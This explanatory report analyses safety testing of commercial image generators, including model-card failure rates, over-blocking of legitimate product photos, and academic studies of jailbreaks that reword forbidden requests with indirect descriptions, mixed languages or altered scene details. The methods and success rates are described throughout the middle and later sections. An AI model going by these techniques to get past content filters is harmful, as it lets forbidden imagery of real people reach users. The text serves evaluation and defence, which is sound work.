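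Something similar seems to have happened in November. The rates that Arab48 reports for Images 2.6 are consistent with 53 failures for Sunburst and 66 for Flare out of 3,077 prompts. Arab48 does not give version 2.5's results on the same prompts, but at its September rate, the older Flare would have failed on about 43 of them. The difference between 43 and 66 would have been significant on a McNemar test, with a p of about 0.035 if no prompt had made both versions fail, and lower if some had. OpenAI found no significant overall difference. If OpenAI used the same statistical test as in September, the older Flare must have done worse in November than in September.

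The prompts may have been harder in November, the grader may have been stricter, or OpenAI may have loosened the filters for both versions. A side-by-side comparison cannot detect looser filters if the company runs the old model behind its current ones, because the change affects both versions equally and the new one still looks on par. To detect it, OpenAI would have to keep a complete copy of an old system, including its filters and their rules, and test it with the current grader.

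### How Google reports changes between versions

Google also publishes numerical safety results, at least for its language models. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* compares that language model with Gemini 2.5 Flash using automated tests, which Google distinguishes from human evaluation and red teaming. It reports results as changes from the older model, with a change of −3.1% on the test of written answers to written prompts. Google says the new model outperformed the old one on safety, so the minus sign presumably means fewer violations.

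The change in failure rate between two models doesn't show how safe either one is. If a company announces that its rate of forbidden pictures has fallen by 3.1 percentage points, the rate may have fallen from 4% to 0.9%, which would remove most of the failures, or from 40% to 36.9%, which would hardly help. OpenAI publishes both rates, which is more useful. Another problem with Google's result is that it measures written answers, so it can't be applied to the company's image models.

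*Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, Google DeepMind's card for the model also known as Nano Banana 2, describes human evaluations of image quality with two groups of prompts. One covers new capabilities, such as infographics and edits based on a rough drawing. The other, which Google calls regression sets, covers popular uses of two earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image. Regression sets would also suit safety tests well. A company could keep every prompt that had ever defeated its safeguards and run them all before each release.

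### What a fixed test set can catch

All of OpenAI's rates for Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 come from fixed test sets, which are very good at detecting whether the many changes between versions have accidentally made a model less safe. For example, a new model that follows instructions more closely may also follow harmful ones. Running thousands of prompts takes little human effort, so a company can repeat the test after every change and see which policy area got worse.

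A fixed set also tests every version in the same way. If human testers attacked the old version in April and the new one in September, the second group might succeed more often only because it had learned from the first. Journalists and outside researchers may concentrate on nudity and public figures, but OpenAI's broad set also covers self-harm and extremism.

The main weakness of a fixed test set is that it doesn't adapt to the system's refusals. When OpenAI turned red teamers' conversations into an automated test in 2025, it kept the attacks they had developed by trial and error against the system as it was then. The red teamers might have tried something else against a later version.

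An adaptive test can give a different result. In September, OpenAI found that Flare showed forbidden sexual pictures half as often as Images 2.0, although the difference wasn't significant. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that an automated search for weaknesses by the security company White Circle succeeded more often against Flare (7.8%) than against GPT-Image-2 (3.3%).

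OpenAI's tests also leave out repeated tries, though its own results suggest that these matter. In the September test, about 51 prompts defeated Images 2.0 and about 34 defeated Sunburst. If all 34 had also defeated Images 2.0, 17 prompts would have defeated only Images 2.0 and none only Sunburst, which is a highly significant difference. For the difference not to be significant, no more than about ten prompts can have defeated both systems. So at least 40 prompts defeated only Images 2.0, and at least 24 defeated only Sunburst.

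One explanation is that the two systems have different weak points. Another is that luck plays a large part, since an image model can draw a different picture each time it receives the same prompt. If every try had a 1.09% chance of success, a user would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture in ten tries, and a 42% chance in 50. If the same few prompts always succeeded and the others always failed, repeating a prompt would not help. The real pattern probably lies between these two cases.

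OpenAI could measure the effect of repeated attempts by running the whole set of prompts several times on one system and counting how many succeed at least once. It already has some of this data from running prompts repeatedly in thinking mode for the April card, but it published only the pooled total. Publishing the share of prompts that succeed at least once in ten tries, alongside the single-try rate, would give readers a much better idea of what a user who keeps trying could get.

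Fixed sets also test only one configuration at a time. OpenAI says its results for Images 2.5 apply to the model and safeguard settings it evaluated. Developers may not use the same settings as ChatGPT. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes setting moderation to "low" for GPT-Image-2. The results for the full set of safeguards don't show how many forbidden pictures would get through with lighter moderation.

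### The cost of blocking too much

OpenAI designed every prompt in the Images 2.0 and 2.5 tests to produce a forbidden picture, so the tests cannot show how often the safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

Even a small rate of false refusals can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose the umbrella company receives a million requests, and 1,000 are for umbrellas. Its filters catch 96% of those and wrongly block 1% of the rest. They block 960 requests for umbrellas and 9,990 requests that the rules allow. More than nine in ten of the blocks are mistakes, although the filters classify about 99% of all requests correctly.

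User complaints show what such mistakes can look like. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone who works in the lingerie and sleepwear industry says that Nano Banana Pro had greatly reduced the cost of photographing models but then, within a few days, began to reject ordinary product pictures. In *API Issue*, a developer reports that GPT-Image-2 blocked a scene of two women in leotards hosting an aerobics show, while ChatGPT always accepted it. According to the error message, the block came at the output stage, in the sexual category, so the model had apparently already drawn the picture.

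Two people's accounts can't show how common the problem is or whether Google or OpenAI changed anything. Some of the refusals may also have been correct. But the accounts do suggest that false refusals are most likely in trades whose ordinary work looks similar to something the rules forbid. For example, a filter that hardly anyone else notices may block a clothing seller's whole product line.

How strict a filter should be depends partly on where the picture will appear. OpenAI's *Sora 2* describes stricter thresholds for material in the social feed of the company's video-generation app. Strangers will see that material, so it may be reasonable to accept some wrongful blocks to keep violent videos out of the feed. The same block could be a bigger problem in a private workspace where a film-maker is planning a battle scene.

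Safe completions, in which the system draws a toned-down version of a request instead of refusing it, make false refusals harder to count. An illustrator who needs a wounded soldier for a history book might receive a healthy one, and a program that looks only for refusals would record a success. A fair test would have to check whether the picture contains what the user asked for.

OpenAI published rates of wrongful refusal for its 2025 image generator, so it knows how to measure them. For each policy area, it could test the old and new versions on both the forbidden requests and permitted requests that resemble them, such as swimwear catalogues, surgical diagrams and war photographs for a museum. It could then publish both error rates. If the new version let through fewer forbidden pictures without refusing more permitted requests, OpenAI would have good evidence that its filters had become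 more accurate and not just stricter.

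## Why a reworded request can pass the checks

The chance that a rewording attack succeeds on a given try is the product of three other chances:

chance of success = chance of passing the prompt filter × chance that the model then draws the forbidden picture × chance that the output filter misses it

Suppose a company bans pictures of cats from its image system. One kind of rewording passes the prompt filter 40% of the time, the model draws a cat for half of the requests that get through, and the output filter misses one cat in 20. This rewording then works on 1% of tries. Researchers have suggested several reasons why companies cannot easily reduce any of these chances to zero.

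### The filter and the image model interpret words differently

A prompt filter learns to sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones, while an image model learns which words go with which pictures. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. A rewording exploits it when

R(filter, new wording) ≪ R(filter, original wording)

R(model, new wording) ≈ R(model, original wording)

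where R is how recognisable the forbidden thing is to the filter or to the image model. In other words, the new wording hides the cat from the filter but not from the model.

Researchers cannot observe R directly, so the evidence for the mismatch comes from how filters and models behave. Li and colleagues tested six rewording methods against two prompt filters, a small text classifier and ShieldGemma, a language model built for moderation. Their own method's bypass rate fell from 75% against the classifier to 49% against ShieldGemma, but the rates for two older methods rose, from 34% to 59% and from 3% to 32%. If ShieldGemma were simply the better filter, all the rates should have fallen. The results contradict the paper's statement that ShieldGemma was consistently harder to bypass, but they fit the idea that each filter interprets text in its own way.

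Reworded prompts that pass the filter often fail to produce unsafe pictures. When Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, two of the older methods got 93% and 100% of their prompts through. But one automatic judge flagged none of the first pictures from those prompts, and a second flagged only 2% and 13%. The researchers think these methods change a prompt so much that the image model can no longer infer what it was supposed to draw. In a commercial system, the model's own safety training could also prevent unsafe pictures, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

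The mismatch therefore helps an attacker only when the filter doesn't recognize a reworded request that the model can still interpret. More wordings may meet this condition if a company releases an image model that interprets indirect descriptions better but keeps the old filter. This is one reason a newer version might be easier to bypass.

### Whether a better filter can close the gap

An obvious remedy is a filter that understands text at least as well as the image model does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a much weaker filter cannot always detect harmful prompts. The proof concerns language models and uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that anyone can create quickly but that take a moderately large amount of computation to solve. In the proof, a language model solves a puzzle in the prompt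 and follows the harmful instruction hidden inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

Ball and colleagues concede that a model built this way behaves unnaturally, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum, a system for digital contracts, that many had considered theoretical until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise a perfect prompt filter, but the proof does not show how often a real filter will fail.

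The proof also assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this by arguing that a company with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. The argument is weaker for image systems, because a language model that reads prompts very well may not be able to generate images. So a company can sensibly use a strong language model to guard an image model, and OpenAI has moved toward this by adopting checks based on language models.

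### Many wordings lead to the same picture

The owner of the cat system could ban the words "cat" and "kitten" and the names of breeds. A user could still describe the animal by its looks or habits, or refer to a famous cartoon cat, in any language the model can process. A description with five parts, each of which can be phrased in ten ways, has 100,000 possible wordings, far more than the owner can list.

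Word lists also block harmless requests. The owner's list would stop a jeweller from making a picture of a cat's-eye ring. Cheng and colleagues found that some image systems rely heavily on sensitive words, whatever the context. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 refused a request for a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the game Minecraft.

A filter that compares meanings can deal with many wordings at once. In the version that *Disciplined Diffusion* describes, the owner stores a set of forbidden prompts, and the filter measures how far each request is from them in meaning. It blocks the request if

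distance to the nearest forbidden prompt < τ

where τ (tau) is a threshold that the owner chooses. Most of the 100,000 descriptions of a cat will be close to one another, so a few stored prompts may be enough to block nearly all of them. But a roundabout description could be farther from the stored prompts than a request for a lynx or a bag of cat food. If the owner raises τ enough to catch the description, the filter will block the lynx and the cat food too.

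Having many possible wordings helps an attacker only if some of them pass the filter and still lead the model to draw the forbidden image. Many are near-copies of each other that the filter will treat alike, and many others are so vague that the model will draw something else, such as a fox.

### Harmless parts can add up to a forbidden whole

Suppose the owner allows cats and goldfish but bans pictures of a cat eating a goldfish. No single word in such a request is forbidden, and a harmless request for a cat sleeping beside a goldfish tank would mention the same two animals. Listing the bad combinations is impractical because a thousand ordinary things make almost 500,000 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The rule may also depend on what the things are doing to each other.

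A filter that reads the whole sentence can solve this problem for a single prompt, but the problem is harder when the parts arrive separately. Images 2.5 analyses an uploaded picture together with the editing instruction, but a user may also add the parts over several messages. According to OpenAI's card, the later monitor checks all the text and images given to the image tool, which may not include everything the user said earlier in the conversation.

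Sometimes the information needed to recognize a harmful request isn't in the system at all. A picture of a particular hat may be a cruel joke that only two classmates would understand, and no filter can detect that from the request or the picture.

### Output filters and the choice of threshold

The best objection to these arguments about language is that an output filter checks the picture, not the wording. Ball and colleagues partly agree, saying that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful output is easy to recognize. But they prove that when harm is hard to judge, an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model.

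But real output filters make mistakes even with nudity, where the harm is easier to judge. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 forbidden images to study how changing the harmless parts of a scene affects image classifiers. The classifiers, which included GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. Rewording a request can therefore affect whether an output filter catches the forbidden content, by changing the scene around it. These figures aren't failure rates for any company's product, since the researchers built the collection to expose this weakness and a product may use other filters.

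An output filter usually gives each picture a score, and the company sets the minimum score at which the system withholds a picture. Suppose the cat filter scores pictures from 0 to 100, and the company tests it on 100 pictures of cats and 10,000 pictures of other things.

| Lowest score that the filter blocks | Cats caught, out of 100 | Other pictures wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
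| 90 | 70 | 10 |
| 50 | 90 | 150 |
| 20 | 98 | 1,200 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 catches 20 more cats and wrongly blocks 140 more pictures, or seven for each extra cat. Lowering it again to 20 catches only eight more cats and wrongly blocks another 1,050 pictures, or about 131 for each extra cat. The remaining cats are the ones the filter scores as least cat-like, so the owner has to block many foxes and small dogs to catch them.

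The right threshold depends on the harm. A company may accept thousands of wrong blocks to stop one picture of child abuse, but very few to stop one of cartoon violence. Changing the threshold only moves the owner from one row of the table to another, while a more accurate filter would improve every row. If rewording tends to produce unusual-looking cats, the filter will catch fewer of them than a test on ordinary cats suggests, at any threshold.

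### How small chances add up over many tries

Even a good set of checks may fail if an attacker can keep trying. In the opening example, each wording had a 1% chance of success. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 wordings is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real tries are not independent, partly because different wordings of a request tend to fail together. If the filter recognises something that all the wordings have in common, it may block every one of them. Suppose that each wording has a 10% chance of success for one forbidden request in ten, and no chance for the other nine. The average is still 1% per try, but 100 tries will almost certainly produce a success only if the request is the vulnerable one. For a forbidden request picked at random, the chance of success is therefore about 10%, compared with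 63% if the tries were independent.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a similar effect in language models that were given repeated tries at solving mathematical problems and answering jailbreak prompts. For any single problem or prompt, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially with the number of tries. In most of the models, the average across many problems or prompts improved more slowly, because each try at some of them was very unlikely to succeed.

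An attacker can improve the wording of a request by seeing which versions the system refuses and which produce something close to the forbidden picture. If each of 100 tries has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If learning raises the chance to 3% for each of the last 50 tries, this rises to 87%.

The 63% figure is probably too high for someone who sends 100 similar wordings of a well-protected request, and too low for someone who learns quickly from the results.

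### Where the prompt and image checks both fail

Two checks that miss different things should together stop far more than either would alone. In OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 in standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If those failures were independent, 2.9% would have got past both (12.7% of 22.8%).

| Mode | Missed by the image check | Missed by the prompt check | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
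|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.7% | 22.8% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Thinking | 23.1% | 52.2% | 12.0% | 12.5% |

In standard mode, both checks missed 27 images, compared with about 20 expected if their misses were independent. The prompt check missed 31% of the images that the image check missed, but only 22% of those the image check caught. This is weak evidence that the checks tend to miss the same images, since chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly once in 15 to 20 tests. In thinking mode, there was almost no overlap beyond what independence predicts.

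Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks that see the same inputs:

missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each check misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures, which is zero if they are independent. OpenAI's figures give a ρ of about 0.08 in standard mode and 0.02 in thinking mode. By this measure, the two checks complemented each other well on OpenAI's prompts. Even with a larger correlation, the second check would be useful as long as it caught something the first missed.

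There is good reason to expect two filters to miss some of the same requests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Two filters could also share a gap in their training. If neither learned what a local symbol means, the second won't catch what the first missed. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) compared prompts about culture-specific content with control prompts on five downloadable image models. On one of them, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the prompt and image filters together stopped 16.4% of the control prompts but only 5.6% of the culture-specific ones.

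An attacker who adapts has a strong incentive to look for prompts that get past both checks. The share of a fixed list that gets past both depends partly on how the testers happened to word it, whereas an adaptive attacker drops wordings that either check blocks and varies the ones that come closest to working. Suppose the prompts behind the 27 images that both of OpenAI's checks missed had something in common. An attacker who discovered what it was could write hundreds more like them, and the checks might catch almost none. The 3.9% is only the share of OpenAI's list that both checks missed, so it doesn't measure how hard such prompts are to find.

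The attacker may also be able to save effort by dealing with the checks one at a time. Using OpenAI's miss rates as a rough guide, and assuming the two checks fail independently, an attacker who had to get past both at once would need about 35 tries on average. One who could get past the prompt check first, and then work on the image check without losing that progress, would need about 12. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work in which attackers broke a text system's safeguards in sequence this way. But they also point out that few inputs may satisfy every check at once, so a change that gets past one may trigger another.

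Their own experiment shows how much the result can depend on the attack. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older language model with weak safety training, and tested them with automated attacks. The best safeguard cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time against the same safeguard. In every comparison precise enough to tell, the combined safeguards let through more attacks than they would have predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

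However, no pair of safeguards in the experiment clearly failed together more often than two separate runs of the same attack succeeded together on an unprotected model. Much of the apparent overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. This suggests that a company should look at which requests keep succeeding, as well as which filters resemble each other. The experiment used text models, so its numbers don't carry over to image systems.

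### Raising the attacker's costs

Safeguards with these weaknesses are still useful. Most security measures work by making an attack slower or more expensive, and layers of checks can do this even if each check misses some attacks. Suppose the owner of the cat system adds another output check that misses one in ten of the cats that get past everything else. If its failures are independent of the others, the chance of success per try falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls from 63% to about 10%, and an attacker would need 1,000 tries to get back to 63%.

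Each layer of checks is more effective when the number of tries is limited. If the owner suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has an 18% chance of success before losing the account, and would need between five and six accounts on average to succeed. A limit of ten requests a day would spread 100 tries over ten days, which gives the owner time to notice the pattern. Someone who is just curious will probably give up. OpenAI does not say in its card for Images 2.0 how many attempts usually lead to a suspension.

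These measures also burden honest users. A clothing seller whose product pictures the system wrongly refuses half the time would reach 20 refusals after about 40 requests, which would look much like an attack. Extra layers add their own false refusals. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of the GPT-4o image generator, refusals by the chat model cut the share of red teamers' conversations that ended in a forbidden result from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised false refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the full stack of seven safeguards had a false refusal rate of 83%, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests of the layers.

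Account limits also do little to hinder work that an attacker does elsewhere. Li and colleagues note that repeatedly querying a live system is costly and exposes an attack to monitoring, and they developed their prompts using only publicly available models. The company sees only the finished attempts. Its output filter can still stop them, but the company has fewer suspicious requests to learn from.

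The defence weakens further when people share wordings that work. One person may spend weeks finding one, then post it online for thousands of others to use. The company can block that wording once it learns of it. If the block also covers close variations, the next attacker has to start again, but if it covers only the exact words, a small change may be enough to produce the forbidden picture again.

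## Academic experiments with reworded prompts

Academic researchers often send a system the same forbidden request twice, once in plain words and once reworded. If the system refuses the plain version but generates an image for the reworded one, and nothing else has changed, the rewording caused the different result.

*SneakyPrompt* (2023), by Yang, Hui and colleagues, was one of the first automated attacks on image systems. Their program altered parts of a blocked prompt and used the system's response to guide the next alteration. It obtained forbidden pictures from Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model that the researchers fitted with several filters, and from DALL·E 2, which had OpenAI's own filters. An attacker therefore didn't need to know how a company's filters worked to get past them.

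The experiment is weak evidence about current products, because OpenAI has replaced both the model and the checks around it. Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *PC2* that SneakyPrompt scored its attempts using CLIP, a model that measures how well words match a picture. SneakyPrompt's prompts may therefore work less well against checks that represent meaning differently.

### Political pictures in ChatGPT

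Choi and colleagues, from KAIST and other South Korean institutions, tested ChatGPT in November 2025. They wrote 240 English prompts for realistic pictures of 36 public figures in inflammatory political scenes. Of these prompts, 121 described the person with an offensive object or making an offensive gesture, and the other 119 specified a political slogan to include in the picture. The researchers used three chat models on ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the same image model, gpt-image-1, drew every picture.

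ChatGPT blocked all 240 prompts in plain English. The researchers then replaced the names of people and objects with indirect descriptions and spread these over several languages. Their program chose languages that were politically remote from the subject. As a control, they also had the program pick languages at random.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0% | 0% | 0% |
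| Indirect descriptions, random languages | 27.9% | 25.4% | 31.7% |
| Indirect descriptions, chosen languages | 86.3% | 68.3% | 76.3% |

Luck cannot explain a jump from 0% to 86%. If plain prompts of this kind had a true success rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes in 240 independent tries would be

(1 − p)²⁴⁰

This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1.2%, so the true rate for plain English was probably lower than that.

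The random-language control shows that mixing languages explains only part of the attack's success. When the researchers translated the reworded prompts into a single language but kept the indirect descriptions, 18.3% still worked on GPT-4o. So indirect description accounts for a modest part of the effect, random languages add somewhat more, and choosing the languages adds most of the rest. This division is rough because the single language was often not English.

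Disguising a prompt too heavily can also make it less effective. On GPT-4o, the researchers tried four degrees of disguise on 60 samples each. The lightest succeeded 68% of the time and the heaviest 73%, while one in between reached 87%. ChatGPT often refused the lightly disguised prompts, and the heavily disguised ones often produced irrelevant pictures. That is the expected pattern if a reworded prompt must be obscure enough to pass the filter but clear enough for the image model to follow.

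People judged the results, which is a strength because automatic judges have inflated many published attack success rates. An attempt counted as a success only if ChatGPT produced a picture, the picture kept the political meaning of the original prompt, and the person was recognisable. Five annotators first practised on 40 other pictures. On the last 20, their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then divided the main set among themselves, so it seems only one person judged each picture.

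The strict definition of success also explains why older attacks did badly in the same study. The researchers tried three of them on GPT-4o with the 121 prompts about objects and gestures. These attacks succeeded on 0%, 5% and 8% of prompts, compared with 88% for the new method. Some of them did get pictures out of ChatGPT, but those pictures did not count as successes because they showed an anonymous person or had lost their political meaning.

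Two features of the design may have raised the new method's rates. ChatGPT sometimes responded to a reworded prompt by offering several interpretations, and the researchers then told it to go ahead with one, which made the attack a short conversation rather than a single prompt. The researchers also tuned the method for each chat model using 60 samples. If these came from the 240 test prompts, the final rates are slightly inflated. But neither feature is likely to account for most of the effect, since even the least successful degree of disguise on GPT-4o worked on about two-thirds of the samples.

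The comparison between chat models is harder to interpret. GPT-5 resisted the attack better than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 then did somewhat worse than GPT-5. Splitting the prompts by type reveals two opposite changes:

| Prompts | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and gestures (121) | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Slogans in the picture (119) | 50.4% | 79.0% |

GPT-5.1 was safer on objects and gestures but much less safe on slogans. The image model was the same throughout, so it can't have caused either change. The chat model may have really improved in the first two categories and regressed in the third, but the researchers had tuned the rewording separately for each chat model, so the two did not receive identical prompts. A company checking for regressions would need to test both versions on the same reworded prompts, then adapt the attack to each.

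Choi and colleagues also ran the 240 prompts on Google's Nano Banana Pro, which produced pictures for 76.7% of the plain prompts and 85.4% of the reworded ones. The rate for reworded prompts was close to GPT-4o's 86.3%, but rewording added only 8.7 percentage points on Google's system, compared with 86 on OpenAI's. Google may have had weaker checks on the prompts, or it may have allowed more political pictures. Without a plain-language baseline, readers can't tell from an attack success rate whether rewording defeated a system's checks or the system would have drawn the picture anyway.

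### A defence against the political rewordings

The researchers also proposed two checks that a company could add without training a new model. The first translates the whole prompt into one language connected with the people in it, so that a filter doesn't have to combine meaning from several languages. This reduced the attack's success rate to 18.3% on GPT-4o, 14.2% on GPT-5 and 18.3% on GPT-5.1. The remaining prompts worked because they described things indirectly, and translation doesn't make those descriptions explicit.

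The second check looks at the finished picture. The researchers took 207 pictures from successful attacks on GPT-4o and 207 harmless pictures of political figures, then tried four publicly available image filters, none of which worked well. The best-known, the safety checker for Stable Diffusion, caught about 15% of the forbidden pictures with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. These filters look mainly for things like nudity and blood, but a forbidden political picture may show only a man in a suit holding a sign.

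One of the four, LlavaGuard, follows a written policy, so the researchers added a section on political pictures. Its recall rose from 16% to 48%, with one false alarm among the 207 harmless pictures. The remaining misses occurred because the filter often failed to recognise heads of state, and treated text in other languages as safe and a false political claim as a simple statement of fact.

The team then combined the two checks. Of the 240 reworded prompts, 44 got past the translation step on GPT-4o, and the image filter caught 16 of the resulting pictures. That left 28 successes:

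28 ÷ 240 = 11.7%

This is a large drop from 86.3%, but the experiment has two important gaps. First, the researchers designed the rewordings to defeat ChatGPT's existing checks and did not adapt them to the translation step. An attacker who knew about that step would probably put less effort into languages and more into descriptions.

The study also provides little evidence on how often the safeguards would block honest users. The harmless pictures tested only the image filter, and one false alarm in 207 is compatible with a true rate of more than 2%. The study gives no false refusal rate for the translation step. A fair test would include harmless prompts that mix languages, such as a bilingual teacher's request for a poster about a national leader.

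### Changing the harmless parts of a scene

The political attack worked mainly against the checks that read the prompt. Xie and colleagues instead targeted the image classifiers that companies use as output filters. These classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content in the researchers' collection. The team then trained a language model on the missed cases to rewrite new prompts by changing the harmless parts of a scene, which made the resulting pictures up to six times as likely to escape detection.

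The rewritten prompts also worked on DALL·E 3, raising the chance of getting a forbidden picture from 0 to over 50%. The researchers also report failures in Nano Banana and in two video systems, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 3. The attack therefore carried over from classifiers the team could test freely to products with other safeguards.

The reliability of the zero success rate for plain prompts depends on how many were tried. No successes in ten tries, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The headline figure is given without the number of tries, but a rise to over 50% would be hard to attribute to chance unless the test was very small.

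The result also concerns an old system, which OpenAI had replaced several times in ChatGPT by the time the study came out in July 2026. It is good evidence that this kind of attack can get past a commercial product's safeguards, but it does not give a failure rate for Images 2.0 or later models.

### Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5

The political study concentrated on OpenAI's products. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It reported the safe rates of 52% and 40% on the public benchmark T2ISafety, using 315 plainly worded prompts in eight categories and the benchmark's own automatic judge. The paper's summary gives the rates as 60% and 48%, possibly because it averages over prompts instead of categories.

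In a separate test, the researchers used reworded prompts from two published attack methods, PGJ and GenBreak. They tried 100 prompts from each method in each of three categories, once per prompt. Grok 4 Fast, a language model from xAI, scored the pictures for toxicity, and any picture that scored above 0.5 counted as harmful.

| Share of prompts yielding a harmful picture | Nano Banana Pro, PGJ | Nano Banana Pro, GenBreak | Seedream 4.5, PGJ | Seedream 4.5, GenBreak |
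|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 3% | 25% | 4% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 2% | 25% | 16% | 19% |
| Hate | 4% | 33% | 23% | 84% |
| Average | 3.0% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 38.3% |

Nano Banana Pro's average differed ninefold between the two attacks, so someone who tested it only with PGJ might have called it very safe. The team took the GenBreak prompts, at least, from a public collection rather than adapting them to the two products. A determined attacker could well do better than 27.7%.

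Seedream's higher average under GenBreak comes entirely from the hate category, where 84% of the prompts succeeded. It let through fewer harmful pictures than Nano Banana Pro for nudity and slightly fewer for violence, though the violence gap could easily be chance. A company mainly worried about nudity would therefore find Seedream the safer choice, even though its average is worse.

The paper's overall safe rates for this test, 54.0% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.7% for Seedream, exaggerate the gap between the two models. The test with plain prompts counted a refusal as safe, but this one counted only a harmless picture, and Seedream refused more than half of the GenBreak prompts for nudity and violence. If refusals count as safe in both tests, the rates under GenBreak become 72.3% and 61.7%, and the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 11.

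The evaluation also doesn't measure the effect of rewording, because the researchers did not run plain versions of the same requests. Nano Banana Pro produced harmful images for between 40% and 48% of the plain T2ISafety prompts, depending on which of the paper's figures is right, and for 27.7% of the reworded GenBreak prompts. The two tests covered different categories and used different prompts and judges, so the lower GenBreak rate doesn't show that rewording made the system safer.

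Ma and colleagues ran a third test based on China's rules for generative AI. It used a different judge, the model Qwen3-VL, and people decided the borderline cases. In that test, 28.0% of Nano Banana Pro's results and 32.5% of Seedream's were unsafe. Both systems were weak on privacy and intellectual property, where a picture can break the rules without looking offensive.

### Older and newer downloadable models

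Outside researchers can control an experiment more tightly with downloadable models, because they can choose the filters and keep the model unchanged. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of 6,432 forbidden prompts in 14 categories, including theft, drugs, logos and political figures. The researchers ran it on eight downloadable models, made two pictures for each prompt, and counted the prompt as a success if their automatic judge flagged at least one.

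The judge was a small model that received a description of the forbidden element to look for in each case. It was right about 91.8% of pictures, which is good, but taking the worse of two pictures magnifies some of its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 8.2% of harmless pictures, and its errors were independent, a prompt that produced two harmless pictures would still count as a success about 16% of the time:

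1 − 0.918² ≈ 0.16

Without any filters or rewording, the models drew forbidden pictures for between 77% and 92% of the prompts. More capable models tended to have higher rates:

| Model | All categories | Explicit pornography | Illegal trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% | 97.6% | 52.6% |
| PixArt-alpha | 77.4% | 20.8% | 88.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.0% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
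| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% | 83.4% | 91.6% |
| HiDream | 90.3% | 78.1% | 80.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew pornography for almost every prompt that sought it. Most of the stronger models in the table did so noticeably less often, an improvement that is not visible in the averages. The researchers suspect that developers concentrated their efforts on pornography. The stronger models drew scenes of illegal trade more often, probably because these scenes require a model to draw several things in the right relation to each other, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 did badly.

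How the researchers selected the prompts favours this result. They began with 12,251 prompts, had a language model polish the wording, and dropped those that failed to produce the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 and another recent model, FLUX. Those two models were therefore bound to score high. HiDream wasn't used in the selection and still scored 90.3%, so selection can't be the whole explanation. But prompts that work on one capable model may also work on others, which would make the older models look safer than they would on a random sample.

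The benchmark also shows how well filters work before anyone tries to get round them. Zhang and colleagues put several around Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Filter | Prompts that still yielded a forbidden picture |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| List of banned words | 11.9% |
| Classifier that reads the prompt | 17.0% |
| First image classifier, NSFW-I | 66.2% |
| Second image classifier, Q16 | 51.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% |

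The banned-word list did best of the individual filters, but the researchers had compiled it specifically for the benchmark's categories. The prompts were also unusually explicit, because polishing had made their forbidden meaning clearer.

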